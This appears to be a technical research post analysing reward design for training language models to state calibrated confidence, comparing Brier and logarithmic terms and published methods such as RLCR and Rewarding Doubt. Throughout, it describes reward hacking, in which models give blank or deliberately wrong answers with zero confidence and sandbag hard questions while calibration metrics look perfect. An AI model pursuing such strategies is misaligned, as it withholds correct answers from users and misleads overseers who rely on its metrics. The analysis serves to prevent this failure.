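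For the Brier term, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), with slope 2p − 1. Small improvements to an answer therefore raise the reward if p is above 0.5 and lower it if p is below 0.5. A model that only made small changes would get better at the questions it usually solves and worse at the others. A model that tries a blank answer can reach the maximum directly.

Consider a GRPO group of eight responses to one question. Seven are sincere attempts with q = 0.7, of which five are right and two are wrong. The eighth is blank, with q = 0. Under the Brier term, their rewards and advantages are:

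| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, q = 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Wrong, q = 0.7 | −0.49 | −0.31 |
| Blank, q = 0 | 0 | +0.18 |

The blank response gets twice the advantage of a correct one, so the update makes the model leave its answer blank a little more often. The same happens the next time a group includes a blank response.

Damani and colleagues tested this directly. They took a model that they had already trained for correctness on HotpotQA, and that answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, and continued training it with only the Brier term as the reward. One version applied the update to the entire output, and the other applied it only to the uncertainty analysis and stated confidence, which come after the answer.

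| | Right | Calibration error | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Brier term, entire output | 0% | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 |
| Brier term, analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

When the update covered the entire output, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its calibration was perfect because it got every question wrong, on HotpotQA and on six other test sets. Tan and colleagues also found near-zero accuracy when the reward was only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score. Damani and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving too far from the starting model might reduce the collapse, but the reward would still push accuracy down.

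Masking prevented the collapse and kept accuracy at 62.0%. Calibration error was low, at 0.08, but the AUROC of 0.53 is barely better than chance. A model that was right 62% of the time and wrote 0.62 after every answer would have a mean Brier score of 0.236, practically the same as the 0.24 in the table. So the model seems to have learned roughly how often it is right, but very little about which answers are right.

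Rewarding Doubt did far better on this point, with an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA. The two experiments differ in the model, the scoring rule, the update algorithm and the questions, so the cause isn't clear. Damani and colleagues suggest that correctness training may have left their starting model with less varied outputs, making it a poor one to train further. They also suggest that training for accuracy and calibration together may help the model learn both. Their combined reward reached an AUROC of 0.69 on the same test, but that run started from the base model, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

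### Does the criticism apply to the earlier methods?

Damani and colleagues criticise Rewarding Doubt and SaySelf for optimising only calibration. They warn that this can harm accuracy, particularly in larger models, which may learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. They present their run on the entire output as a version of both methods.

Rewarding Doubt never updates the model on its answers, so this description of it is unfair. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that when they introduce their masked run, crediting the earlier work with showing that restricting the update can preserve accuracy. A larger model might be better at finding a wrong answer that earns a high reward, but without updates on answers, training would not make that answer more likely.

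The experiments of Bani-Harouni and colleagues also show that the freezing, not the bonus of 0.25 for right answers, protected accuracy. Accuracy was 62.8% without the bonus and 63.1% with it, and calibration was almost identical. If training could have changed the answers, the bonus would have been too small to remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Assuming the bonus is added to the linearly rescaled reward, an honest answer with a success probability of 0.5 would earn about 0.92 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with a confidence of 0 would earn 1. An honest answer would need a success probability of about 0.7 to earn as much.

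The criticism fits SaySelf better, because its reward has the same flaw and the method as described has nothing to protect the answer. Yet Xu and colleagues saw no collapse. One likely reason is that the supervised stage used only correct responses, which would have made blank answers rare in the samples and left reinforcement learning few to reinforce. The reinforcement learning stage also took about an hour or less on four graphics cards, and longer training might have changed the outcome.

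Another experiment by Xu and colleagues gives a small hint that the incentive was present. They tried a simpler reward of +q for a right answer and −q for a wrong one. This reward isn't proper, but a deliberately wrong answer can never earn more than 0, while a right one can earn up to 1. Accuracy was higher with the simpler reward on five of the six test sets, by up to about four points, but AUROC fell to around 0.5. The differences in accuracy are small enough that they could have other causes, but they are in the direction we would expect if the incentive was present.

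### What freezing leaves out

Rewarding Doubt cannot make the answers better, because the reward never reaches them. Trainers who want higher accuracy as well need a separate source of improvement. They can train for correctness first and for confidence afterwards, as in the masked run above, or they can do both at once with separate signals. Ma and colleagues do the latter. For each response, they compute one advantage from correctness and another from the confidence reward, and use

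sum over reasoning tokens of ρ · A(correctness) + sum over confidence tokens of ρ · A(confidence),

where ρ is the clipped ratio between a token's new and old probability, as in PPO. They divide this sum by the response's length and average it over the group. A blank answer then gets no credit for its well-judged confidence of 0, because the confidence advantage never reaches the tokens that produced the blank. The two signals still meet in the shared weights, so the separation is not complete.

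Freezing also limits how the model can learn to judge its own work. In Rewarding Doubt, the model states its confidence straight after the answer, with no room to check it first. In the masked run of Damani and colleagues, the model can analyse its answer before stating a confidence, and what follows the answer should not affect its grade. But neither method rewards the model for solving a problem in a way that makes mistakes easier to spot, such as working it out by two different routes, because that work comes before the answer, where the confidence reward has no effect.

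## When the best answer and the honest confidence win together

Training can change both the answer and the confidence q stated with it. A combined reward is *jointly proper* if the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true probability of being right. The Brier term alone is not jointly proper, because a blank answer with q = 0 gets the maximum reward. Adding 1 for a right answer fixes this.

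### Comparing answers by their honest value

As shown earlier, adding a constant bonus for a right answer to a proper scoring rule leaves q = p as the best number to state. This holds for every answer the model could give, good or bad, so a dishonest number never earns more than the honest one after the same answer. To find the best combination, we only need to compare answers by their *honest value*,

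W(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p),

which is the expected reward of an answer with success probability p when the model states q = p. The reward is jointly proper if W rises with p.

For z plus the Brier term, a right answer pays 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² and a wrong one pays −q². The honest value is therefore

W(p) = p(2p − p²) − (1 − p)p² = p².

Suppose a quiz asks who directed a certain film. The model has two names in mind, one with a 55% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance, and it could also leave the answer blank. If it states its confidence honestly, the expected rewards are:

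| Answer | Success probability | z alone | Brier term alone | z plus Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.2475 | 0.3025 |
| Second name | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier term alone ranks the three answers in exactly the wrong order, and adding z reverses it.

These figures assume honest confidence, q = p. In general, the expected reward for z plus the Brier term is p² − (q − p)². With q = 0.9, the first name gets 0.18, still more than the second name gets with honest confidence. The second name at the same q gets −0.27, less than a blank. A sincere answer beats a blank only while q is below 2p, so an overconfident model may do better to leave hard questions blank until it has learned to state lower numbers.

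### Why one comparison is enough

To see how the honest value changes with p for other rewards, differentiate it:

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p)].

The bracket is the slope of the expected reward as the stated confidence changes, at the point q = p. A proper reward has its maximum there, so the slope is zero, which leaves

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

If the success probability rises by one percentage point, one more answer in a hundred is right, and each answer that changes from wrong to right adds f − g to the reward. The honest confidence also rises, but adjusting the stated confidence to match barely changes the expected reward, which is nearly flat around its maximum.

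The honest value therefore rises with p wherever a right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. For z plus the Brier term, the difference between the two rewards is 2p, which is positive for every p above zero. For the Brier term alone, the difference is 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half.

It isn't necessary to check this gap at every confidence. As q rises, a proper reward pays more for right answers and less for wrong ones, or at least never the reverse, so the gap can only widen. Using the weight w(q) from the slope formula, we can write this as

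f(q) − g(q) = f(0) − g(0) + ∫₀^q w(x) dx.

The weight is never negative, so the gap is smallest at q = 0. If f(0) is at least g(0), the gap is never negative and W never falls. If f(0) is below g(0), the gap stays negative for a while as q rises from 0, and W falls over that stretch. A proper reward therefore gives no incentive to choose a worse answer exactly when

f(0) ≥ g(0).

(Here f(0) and g(0) are the limits as q approaches 0, because some rewards have no finite value at 0 itself.)

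This condition compares a right answer and a wrong answer, both stated with zero confidence. The scoring rule gives the right answer the worst possible score and the wrong answer the best, so the bonus for being right has to make up the difference. Under the Brier term, the difference is 1, and a bonus of 1 offsets it exactly. Under the logarithmic term, the score for the right answer falls without limit as the stated confidence q approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

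The formula also shows that W is *convex*, meaning that its slope never decreases, so W can fall only in a single stretch at its start. A proper reward that fails the condition therefore fails on an unbroken range of success probabilities starting at zero, which covers the questions the model finds hardest.

Since z plus the Brier term only just meets the condition, its honest value barely rises at first as the chance of being right increases from zero. When the model's best answer has a 5% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns on average only 0.0025 more than a blank, so the incentive to try is very small.

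### The two published theorems

Damani and colleagues use the name Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR) for training with the reward z − (q − z)². They prove in Theorem 1 that, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct. They also prove that when every answer is stated with its honest confidence, the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

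Their appendix proves a more general version for rewards of the form λz − S(q, z), where λ is the bonus for a right answer and S is a proper scoring rule written as a penalty. The second part of the theorem then holds if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier penalty, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The condition is correct, but the printed proof contains two sign errors. It adds the penalty for a wrong answer to the honest value instead of subtracting it, and it ends with a slope of S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) instead of λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). The corrected slope is the gap f − g in different notation.

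Tan and colleagues start from the pair f and g and require three properties. More confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one, the reward must be proper, and the honest value must never fall. They call a reward with these properties "non-hackable". For f and g with continuous slopes, they prove that all three hold exactly when

- a single weight w(q) equals both f′(q)/(1 − q) and −g′(q)/q,
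- w(q) is never negative, and
- f(0) ≥ g(0) in the limit.

If the weight is positive everywhere, the result is strict, meaning that only the best answer with its honest confidence earns the maximum. RLCR's reward is strict even though f(0) and g(0) are equal, because f(q) and g(q) differ whenever q is above 0. A reward of z alone satisfies only the weaker version, because its weight is zero and the best answer earns the maximum whatever confidence the model states.

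The general form in RLCR's appendix already covers the rewards in Tan and colleagues' result, which they describe as more general because the bonus for a right answer can vary with the stated confidence. Adding a constant to f leaves the best q unchanged, so any proper f and g can be rewritten as a constant bonus plus a proper scoring rule. Tan and colleagues' advance is showing that checking the condition at zero is enough.

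The theorem also shows how to build such rewards from a nonnegative weight, by integrating it to get f and g and choosing f(0) to be at least g(0). A constant weight of 2, with f(0) = g(0) = 0, gives f(q) = 2q − q² and g(q) = −q², which is RLCR's reward again.

### Answering properly only part of the time

One possible objection is that this argument treats W as if some answer were available at every success probability. A model whose best answer has p = 0.55 may have no answer with p = 0.30, so it isn't obvious that the model could exploit a higher honest value at 0.30.

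Tan and colleagues show that it would. The model can answer properly about 55% of the time (0.30/0.55), write gibberish otherwise, and always state a confidence of 0.30. It is then right 30% of the time and earns W(0.30) on average. It can reach any success probability below its best in the same way. Under the Brier term alone, lowering its success probability from 0.55 to 0.30 raises its expected reward from −0.2475 to −0.21. Under z plus the Brier term, the same change lowers its expected reward from 0.3025 to 0.09.

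This strategy matters mainly for the proof, because a model can earn more by cheating in simpler ways. Under the Brier term alone, it would earn −0.135 by stating 0 whenever it has written gibberish and 0.55 otherwise, and 0 by writing gibberish and stating 0 every time. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove a similar result for human experts who can recommend a random mixture of actions. Because the curve is convex, a mixture never earns more than the best single action in it.

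If a worse answer earns more than the best one, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns at least as much as that worse answer. So for any question, we can compare the honest value of the model's best answer with g(0), the reward for a deliberately wrong answer. Under a jointly proper reward, the honest value is never below g(0). Under other rewards, it may be above g(0) on easy questions and below it on hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that such selective failures could go unnoticed if overall accuracy rises during training.

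### What the model earns by knowing more

The convexity of W explains why a model earns more by checking its work, even if its answers stay the same. Under z plus the Brier term, an answer with p = 0.5 has an honest value of 0.25. If a check divides such answers into two equal groups, one with p = 0.9 and the other with p = 0.1, the average honest value becomes

(0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41.

The gain is 0.16. For this reward, the gain from a check always equals the variance of the success probabilities it reveals. The Brier term alone would give the same gain, because the check doesn't change the answers here and so doesn't change the bonus for right ones.

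A model that can change its answer can gain more. Suppose that when the first answer fails the check, another candidate has a 40% chance of being right:

| What the model does | Answers right | z alone | z plus Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, states 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Checks and adjusts only its confidence | 50% | 0.50 | 0.410 |
| Checks and changes answers that fail | 65% | 0.65 | 0.485 |

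With z alone, checking an answer raises the reward only if it leads to a better answer, but with the combined reward, checking also helps when the model only learns which of its answers to doubt. A model could therefore learn to check its work on questions where it has no better answer, and might later find one.

The same effect appears in the literature on paying human experts. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states as a lemma that if two forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and are graded with a proper scoring rule, the better-informed one expects the higher score. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* treats scoring rules as contracts with experts and relies on these rules rewarding expertise as well as honesty.

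*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves a kind of converse. For any decision problem, there is a proper scoring rule under which every piece of information is worth exactly as much to the expert as it is to the person making the decision. In the proof, the expert reports a probability, the rule selects the best decision for that probability, and the expert receives the resulting value of that decision. Trainers who choose f and g are therefore choosing which kinds of self-knowledge to reward. The Brier term weights all confidence levels equally, so splitting answers with 0.5 confidence into equal groups at 0.4 and 0.6 earns the same reward as splitting answers with 0.9 confidence into equal groups at 0.8 and 1.

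### Where accuracy can still lose

Damani and colleagues write that the calibration term "comes at no cost in accuracy". Their theorem supports this when the model's information is fixed and it chooses between finished answers. But in training, the model also learns how to reason before it answers, and different ways of reasoning leave it with different information.

Suppose a model can use only one of two methods on a hard problem. A rough estimate is right half the time, with no sign of when it is wrong. An exact calculation visibly fails in half of all cases, leaving no usable answer. When it doesn't fail, its answer is right 90% of the time.

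| Method | Answers right | z alone | z plus Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate | 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Exact calculation | 45% | 0.45 | 0.405 |

The exact calculation earns a much higher combined reward than the estimate, although it gets fewer answers right. The model gains more reward by stating low confidence when the calculation fails than it loses through lower accuracy. The conflict could disappear if the model had room to switch to the estimate after each failure, but responses have a maximum length and some problems use all of it.

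Whether this is a flaw depends on what the answers are for. Software that can pass failed cases to a person would do better with the exact calculation, but the estimate would score higher on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

No strictly proper reward avoids the problem entirely, because the honest value must curve upwards for honesty to be the only optimum. A larger bonus for right answers makes the problem less likely. In this example, the estimate would earn more if the bonus were above 4.1 instead of 1.

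A similar conflict can arise between questions. The slope of p² is 2p, so the same increase in p adds more to the honest value when the answer is already likely to be right. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, while going from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only 0.08, despite producing twice as many extra right answers. This matters when a model can't give its best possible answer to every question. A real model uses the same weights for all of them, so a change that helps with some may hurt others. RLCR's reward would then favour improving answers that are already fairly good, while z alone would count every extra right answer equally.

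### The older theory of expert advice

Much of this theory is older than language models. According to Tan and colleagues, Shuford, Albert and Massengill's *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966) considers someone who gives several possible answers with a probability for each, and who receives a constant bonus if the right answer is among them. It also derives a general form for proper rewards that is almost the same as the recipe above. But that form does not require the honest value to rise, so it includes rewards that favor a deliberately wrong answer.

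Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971) is among the works that Chen and colleagues credit with describing proper scoring rules through convex functions. With only two outcomes, the idea is easy to draw. For a fixed stated confidence q, the expected reward is a straight line in p, running from g(q) at p = 0 to f(q) at p = 1. Under a proper reward, no other line is higher at p = q. The honest value is therefore the upper edge of all these lines, and each line touches it where p = q. This gives the reward from the curve:

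f(q) = W(q) + (1 − q) · W′(q)

g(q) = W(q) − q · W′(q).

Any convex curve produces a proper reward in this way, and if the curve never falls, the reward also favours the best answer. With W = p², the formulas give 2q − q² and −q², as expected.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers an expert who recommends an action to a principal, such as the owner of a firm, and forecasts its outcome. The principal always follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the expert by a formula. For a language model, the answer corresponds to the action and the mark it receives to the outcome.

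They show that scoring only the forecast can lead to bad advice. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, while a poor one always leads to the same bad outcome. Under their version of the Brier score, an honest expert would expect to score 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for the poor one. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes the same conflict, in which an expert rewarded for accuracy gains by steering the principal towards predictable actions. A deliberately wrong answer is an extreme case, since it is certain to be marked wrong.

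Othman and Sandholm studied the problem in 2010 for two outcomes, good and bad, which correspond to right and wrong answers. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites their result that no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives when the principal always chooses the action with the best forecast. The condition at zero confidence shows why. A symmetric rule gives the same reward if we swap the two outcomes and their probabilities, so f(0) = g(1). The reward for a wrong answer falls as confidence rises, so g(1) < g(0), and therefore f(0) < g(0). The Brier and logarithmic terms are both symmetric, and adding a bonus for right answers breaks the symmetry.

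Researchers have proposed several ways around the conflict. Hudson has several experts compete in a zero-sum game, which removes their incentive to influence the action. Chen and colleagues first consider an expert who forecasts the result of every available action. For the expert to be strictly honest, the principal almost always has to choose at random, giving every action some chance, even those that look bad, because nobody sees what the unchosen actions would have led to. The difficulty isn't quite the same for language models, since a grader with a reference answer could mark every candidate.

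Their second approach is much closer to RLCR. The expert recommends one action and forecasts only its outcome. Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make the principal's preferred action the expert's best recommendation exactly when a suitable convex function represents the principal's preferences. If the function is strictly convex, the same rule can also make an honest forecast the expert's best choice. If a trainer always prefers the answer more likely to be right, p² is one function that represents those preferences, where p is the probability that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues' definition of a scoring rule excludes the logarithmic score because that score can be minus infinity.

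Oesterheld and Conitzer give the same idea a financial interpretation. In their account, a proper rule gives or sells the expert shares in the principal's project. RLCR's reward fits this exactly. Since z is either 0 or 1, z² equals z, and the reward simplifies to

z − (q − z)² = 2qz − q².

Stating a confidence of q is like buying 2q shares in the answer for a total of q². Each share pays 1 if the answer is right, and the next share is priced at the current q. If the answer has probability p = 0.55 of being right, a share is worth 0.55 on average, so the model should keep buying until the price reaches 0.55, which means stating q = 0.55. Once it owns shares, it also profits from choosing an answer that is more likely to be right.

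Under the Brier term alone, the reward is (2q − 1)z − q². When q is below 0.5, the coefficient of z is negative, so the model earns a higher reward if its answer is wrong than if it is right. Adding z to the reward raises the coefficient to 2q, which is zero at q = 0 and positive otherwise.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's general theorem has the same two requirements: the rule must come from a convex function, and the number of shares must never be negative. In the notation used here, the number of shares is f(q) − g(q), so for right and wrong answers their theorem closely matches that of Tan and colleagues. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem also allows curves with corners, while Tan and colleagues assume smooth ones. One of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples is RLCR's formula, apart from a factor of 2 and a constant, neither of which changes the best choice. Neither Damani and colleagues nor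 Tan and colleagues cite this work.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove a limit that would matter if graders gave partial credit, a case that Tan and colleagues leave for later work. Suppose one answer is certain to get half marks, while another is equally likely to get full marks or none. Both have an expected mark of 0.5, so a reward that always favours the answer with the higher expected mark must be the same for both on average. If the model were also rewarded for accurately forecasting the probability of each mark, the first answer would get a higher reward because its mark is easier to predict, even if its expected mark were slightly lower. Training could therefore reward a model for honestly stating its expected mark, but if it also rewarded the model for honestly stating its chance of full marks, it would sometimes favour a worse answer.

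## Why the logarithmic score can pay for wrong answers

A trainer could add the logarithmic score to the correctness signal, just as RLCR adds the Brier term. A right answer would then receive f(q) = 1 + ln q and a wrong one g(q) = ln(1 − q). For any given answer, the best confidence to state is still q = p, but the reward fails the condition f(0) ≥ g(0), so it is not jointly proper.

### Where a blank answer earns more

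The honest value of this reward is

W(p) = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The slope of W is f(p) − g(p) = 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative until p reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269. W starts at 0, falls to −0.31 at that point, and returns to 0 only at p = 0.648, a threshold that Tan and colleagues also report. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 earns exactly 0, so it beats an honest attempt at every question that the model has less than a 64.8% chance of getting right.

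| Success probability | z plus Brier term | z plus logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the film quiz, the model would receive an average reward of −0.14 for giving the name with a 55% chance of being right, and −0.31 for the name with a 30% chance. It would do best to leave the answer blank.

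When p is between 0.269 and 0.648, a slightly better answer gets a slightly higher reward, so a model that made only small changes would keep improving. A blank answer would get a higher reward still, but training can reinforce it only if the model tries one. When p is below 0.269, a small improvement lowers the reward.

Single responses show why. At q = 0.1, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30 and a wrong one earns ln 0.9 = −0.11. Suppose a GRPO group has eight responses to a hard question, all with q = 0.1, and one of them is right. The stated confidence is close to the actual success rate, so the model has done nothing wrong. These are the advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

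| Response | z plus Brier term | z plus logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | +0.175 | −1.05 |
| Each wrong one | −0.025 | +0.15 |

With the logarithmic term, the update makes the only right answer less likely and the seven wrong ones more likely.

Overconfidence makes a blank even more attractive. The threshold of 0.648 assumes that the model states its true success probability, which few models do before training. A model that wrote 0.96 after every answer would have to be right 77% of the time to score higher than a blank. With z plus the Brier term, that figure would be 48%.

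The usual calibration measures would not reveal the problem. Imagine a test in which the model has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, and always states its confidence honestly. It could attempt everything, or it could leave the harder half blank with q = 0:

| | Right | Average reward | ECE | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts everything | 65% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.165 |
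| Leaves the harder half blank | 45% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.045 |

The model's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, while its reward nearly doubles and every calibration measure either stays perfect or improves. The drop can only be detected by measuring accuracy, preferably split by difficulty.

Training doesn't always find this optimum. Damani and colleagues saw accuracy collapse to zero on an artificial guessing task, but not on HotpotQA.

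### A larger bonus shrinks the range

The obvious remedy is to pay more than 1 for a right answer. With a bonus of L, the slope of the honest value becomes L + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below

1/(1 + e^L).

This number is above zero for every finite L, so no bonus protects every question, as Damani and colleagues also show.

The range shrinks quickly, however:

| Bonus L | Honest value falls until p = | A blank earns more below p = | Most a blank can gain |
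|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.648 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.309 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.018 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The last column compares the reward for a blank with the expected reward for an honest attempt, at the success probability where the attempt does worst. At L = 5, a blank scores at most 0.0067 more than an honest attempt, while a confident right answer scores about 5. Training would be unlikely to pick up such a small difference, which would matter only on questions the model almost never solves.

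Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which response is best, so a bonus of 5 with a logarithmic term of weight 1 is equivalent to a bonus of 1 with a weight of 0.2. Tan and colleagues keep the bonus at 1 and vary the weight. They judge that a weight below about 0.1 makes deliberately wrong answers unlikely in practice, even though the reward still fails the condition.

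### Clipping the confidence

A trainer can close the remaining gap by not letting the confidence get too close to 0. Suppose the reward treats any q below c as c, and any q above 1 − c as 1 − c. The lowest possible confidence is then c, and the comparison at zero confidence becomes a comparison at c. If the logarithmic term has weight k, a right answer at that point earns L + k ln c and a wrong one earns k ln(1 − c). The right answer earns at least as much if

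L ≥ k ln((1 − c)/c).

With c = 1/203 and a weight of 1, the bonus has to be at least ln 202, or about 5.3. Tan and colleagues use the equivalent reward with a bonus of 1 and a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. The lowest confidence on their scale is 1/202, just above c, so the model cannot state a confidence low enough for the reward to favor wrong answers. They trace the truncated logarithmic score to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966.

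The repair requires both clipping the confidence and raising the bonus. If the bonus and the weight both stay at 1, the condition holds only when c is at least 0.269, and a model that cannot state a confidence below 27% is not very useful. Clipping at a small c without raising the bonus barely reduces the failure, because it changes the reward only for confidences very close to 0 or 1.

In Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip confidences at 0.001 and use a reward that runs from −1 to 1. At the lowest confidence, a right answer gets −1 and a wrong answer gets 1, so a bonus for right answers would have to be 2 to make up the difference. Their method didn't need a bonus that large because it never trains the answers.

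Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out that all confidences within a clipped range earn the same reward, so the model can't learn to tell them apart. It also can't learn to tell apart answers whose success probability is below c, because with the smallest sufficient bonus, attempting one earns no more than leaving a blank.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast real events. They note that a logarithmic score with a floor under the probabilities is not exactly proper, and they used the Brier score in their main experiments.

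With two outcomes, a floor on probabilities can reward a model for understating its confidence. Suppose the program replaces any probability below 0.001 with 0.001 just before taking its logarithm, but leaves probabilities near 1 alone. If an answer has probability p = 0.002 of being right, stating 0.002 earns −0.0144 on average. Stating 0 earns −6.91 when the answer is right and exactly 0 when it is wrong, which averages −0.0138, so the model does better by stating 0. Limiting the stated confidence q itself to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 avoids this, since a wrong answer stated with q = 0 then earns ln 0.999 instead of 0.

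The repaired reward is weaker than the original at middle values of q but stronger near 0 and 1. The weight w(q) from the slope formula is 2 everywhere for the Brier term. For a logarithmic term multiplied by 0.19, w(q) is about 0.75 at q = 0.5 and 19 at q = 0.99, and it exceeds 2 only when q is below about 0.11 or above about 0.89.

The repaired logarithmic reward also gives the model more reason to attempt hard questions than RLCR's reward, which is z plus the Brier term. When the best answer has a 5% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns about 0.0135 more than a blank under the logarithmic reward, compared with 0.0025 more under RLCR's. Except on questions where p is close to c, the repaired reward discourages blanks more strongly than RLCR's does, even though the logarithmic score is known for encouraging them.

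### Bounded rewards can fail too

People often summarize this by saying that bounded scores are safe and unbounded ones are not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the Brier score's boundedness "critical" and writes that it "forecloses this exploit", meaning the exploit of giving wrong answers with near-zero confidence. In their abstract, Damani and colleagues likewise extend their result to any reward built in the same way from a bounded, proper scoring rule.

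Their appendix is more careful. It shows that for a bounded score, some finite bonus is large enough. It doesn't show that a bonus of 1 is large enough, and for the Brier term that depends on the weight. With a weight of k, the payments are f(q) = 1 − k(1 − q)² and g(q) = −kq², and the honest value is

W(p) = p − kp(1 − p).

At q = 0, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is jointly proper only if k is at most 1. RLCR's reward uses k = 1. With k = 2, the expected reward for reporting honest confidence is 2p² − p, which falls until p = 0.25 and stays negative until p = 0.5. A blank therefore earns more than an honest attempt at any question that the model fails more often than not.

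In general, a blank earns more when p is below (k − 1)/k. With a weight of 3, that means below 0.667, a wider range than for the logarithmic term with a weight of 1. A trainer might well try such a weight to emphasise calibration. A trainer could also choose a weight of 2 by accident, because Brier's original formula gives twice the value of the one used here. Subtracting the original version from z can therefore reward wrong answers.

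A weight below 1 on the Brier penalty leaves a gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools, notes that RLCR's lowest reward for a right answer equals its highest reward for a wrong one. It warns that this may make learning sensitive to the training data, and tries a weight of 1/3. A right answer then earns at least 0.67, whatever the stated confidence, and an honest attempt with a 5% chance of being right earns on average 0.034 more than a blank, instead of 0.0025. However, the penalty for misstating confidence is only a third as large.

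The other half of the summary is also wrong, because some unbounded rewards are jointly proper. Consider the payments

f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q),

which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, derived for evaluating models that may decline to answer. The slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −q/(1 − q), so both give the same weight, w(q) = 1/(1 − q), and the reward is strictly proper. Both payments are 0 at q = 0, which satisfies the condition. The honest value is

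W(p) = p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

with slope −ln(1 − p), which is positive for every p above 0. Yet the payment for a wrong answer falls without limit as q approaches 1, exactly as it does under the logarithmic score:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | −5.91 |

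The logarithmic score is unbounded at both ends of the confidence scale, but only the low end can make a deliberately wrong answer attractive. There, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0, and an honest model risks that penalty whenever it tries to answer a hard question. The unlimited penalty for confident mistakes does not have this effect, because a model that answers wrongly on purpose would state a confidence near 0. The condition in Damani and colleagues' appendix, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ, already allows for this, since it limits the difference only from above.

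For the rewards discussed so far, the payments at q = 0 decide the matter, and the lowest possible reward doesn't:

| Reward | Right, q = 0 | Wrong, q = 0 | Lowest reward | Jointly proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z plus Brier term | 0 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| z plus Brier term, weight 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | No |
| z plus logarithmic term | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | No |
| z plus logarithmic term, clipped at 1/203 | −4.31 | −0.005 | −5.31 | No |
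| The same with a bonus of ln 202 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −5.31 | Yes, for p above 1/203 |
| q if right, q + ln(1 − q) if wrong | 0 | 0 | −∞ | Yes |

### Practical reasons to prefer one score

Bounded rewards still matter in training. Under z plus the Brier term, every reward lies between −1 and 1, so the trainer does not have to choose a clipping constant. The logarithmic score needs one because a single wrong answer with q = 1 would otherwise produce an infinite reward and ruin the update.

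Other parts of the reward then have to fit the constant. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) clipped probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the logarithmic score cannot fall below about −6.9. A response without a readable probability has to score no higher than the worst valid forecast, or the model could gain by breaking the format when its forecast is likely to score badly. They therefore set the penalty for invalid responses at −8 for the logarithmic score, whereas −1 was enough for Brier. They also note that clipping weakens the penalty for extreme overconfidence, a penalty that is a main reason for choosing the logarithmic score.

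Their model forecast whether events would happen, so it had no answer of its own that it could get wrong on purpose for a higher reward, and either score was safe. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the lower calibration error and the one trained on the Brier score had the higher AUROC, so their results don't settle which score to use.

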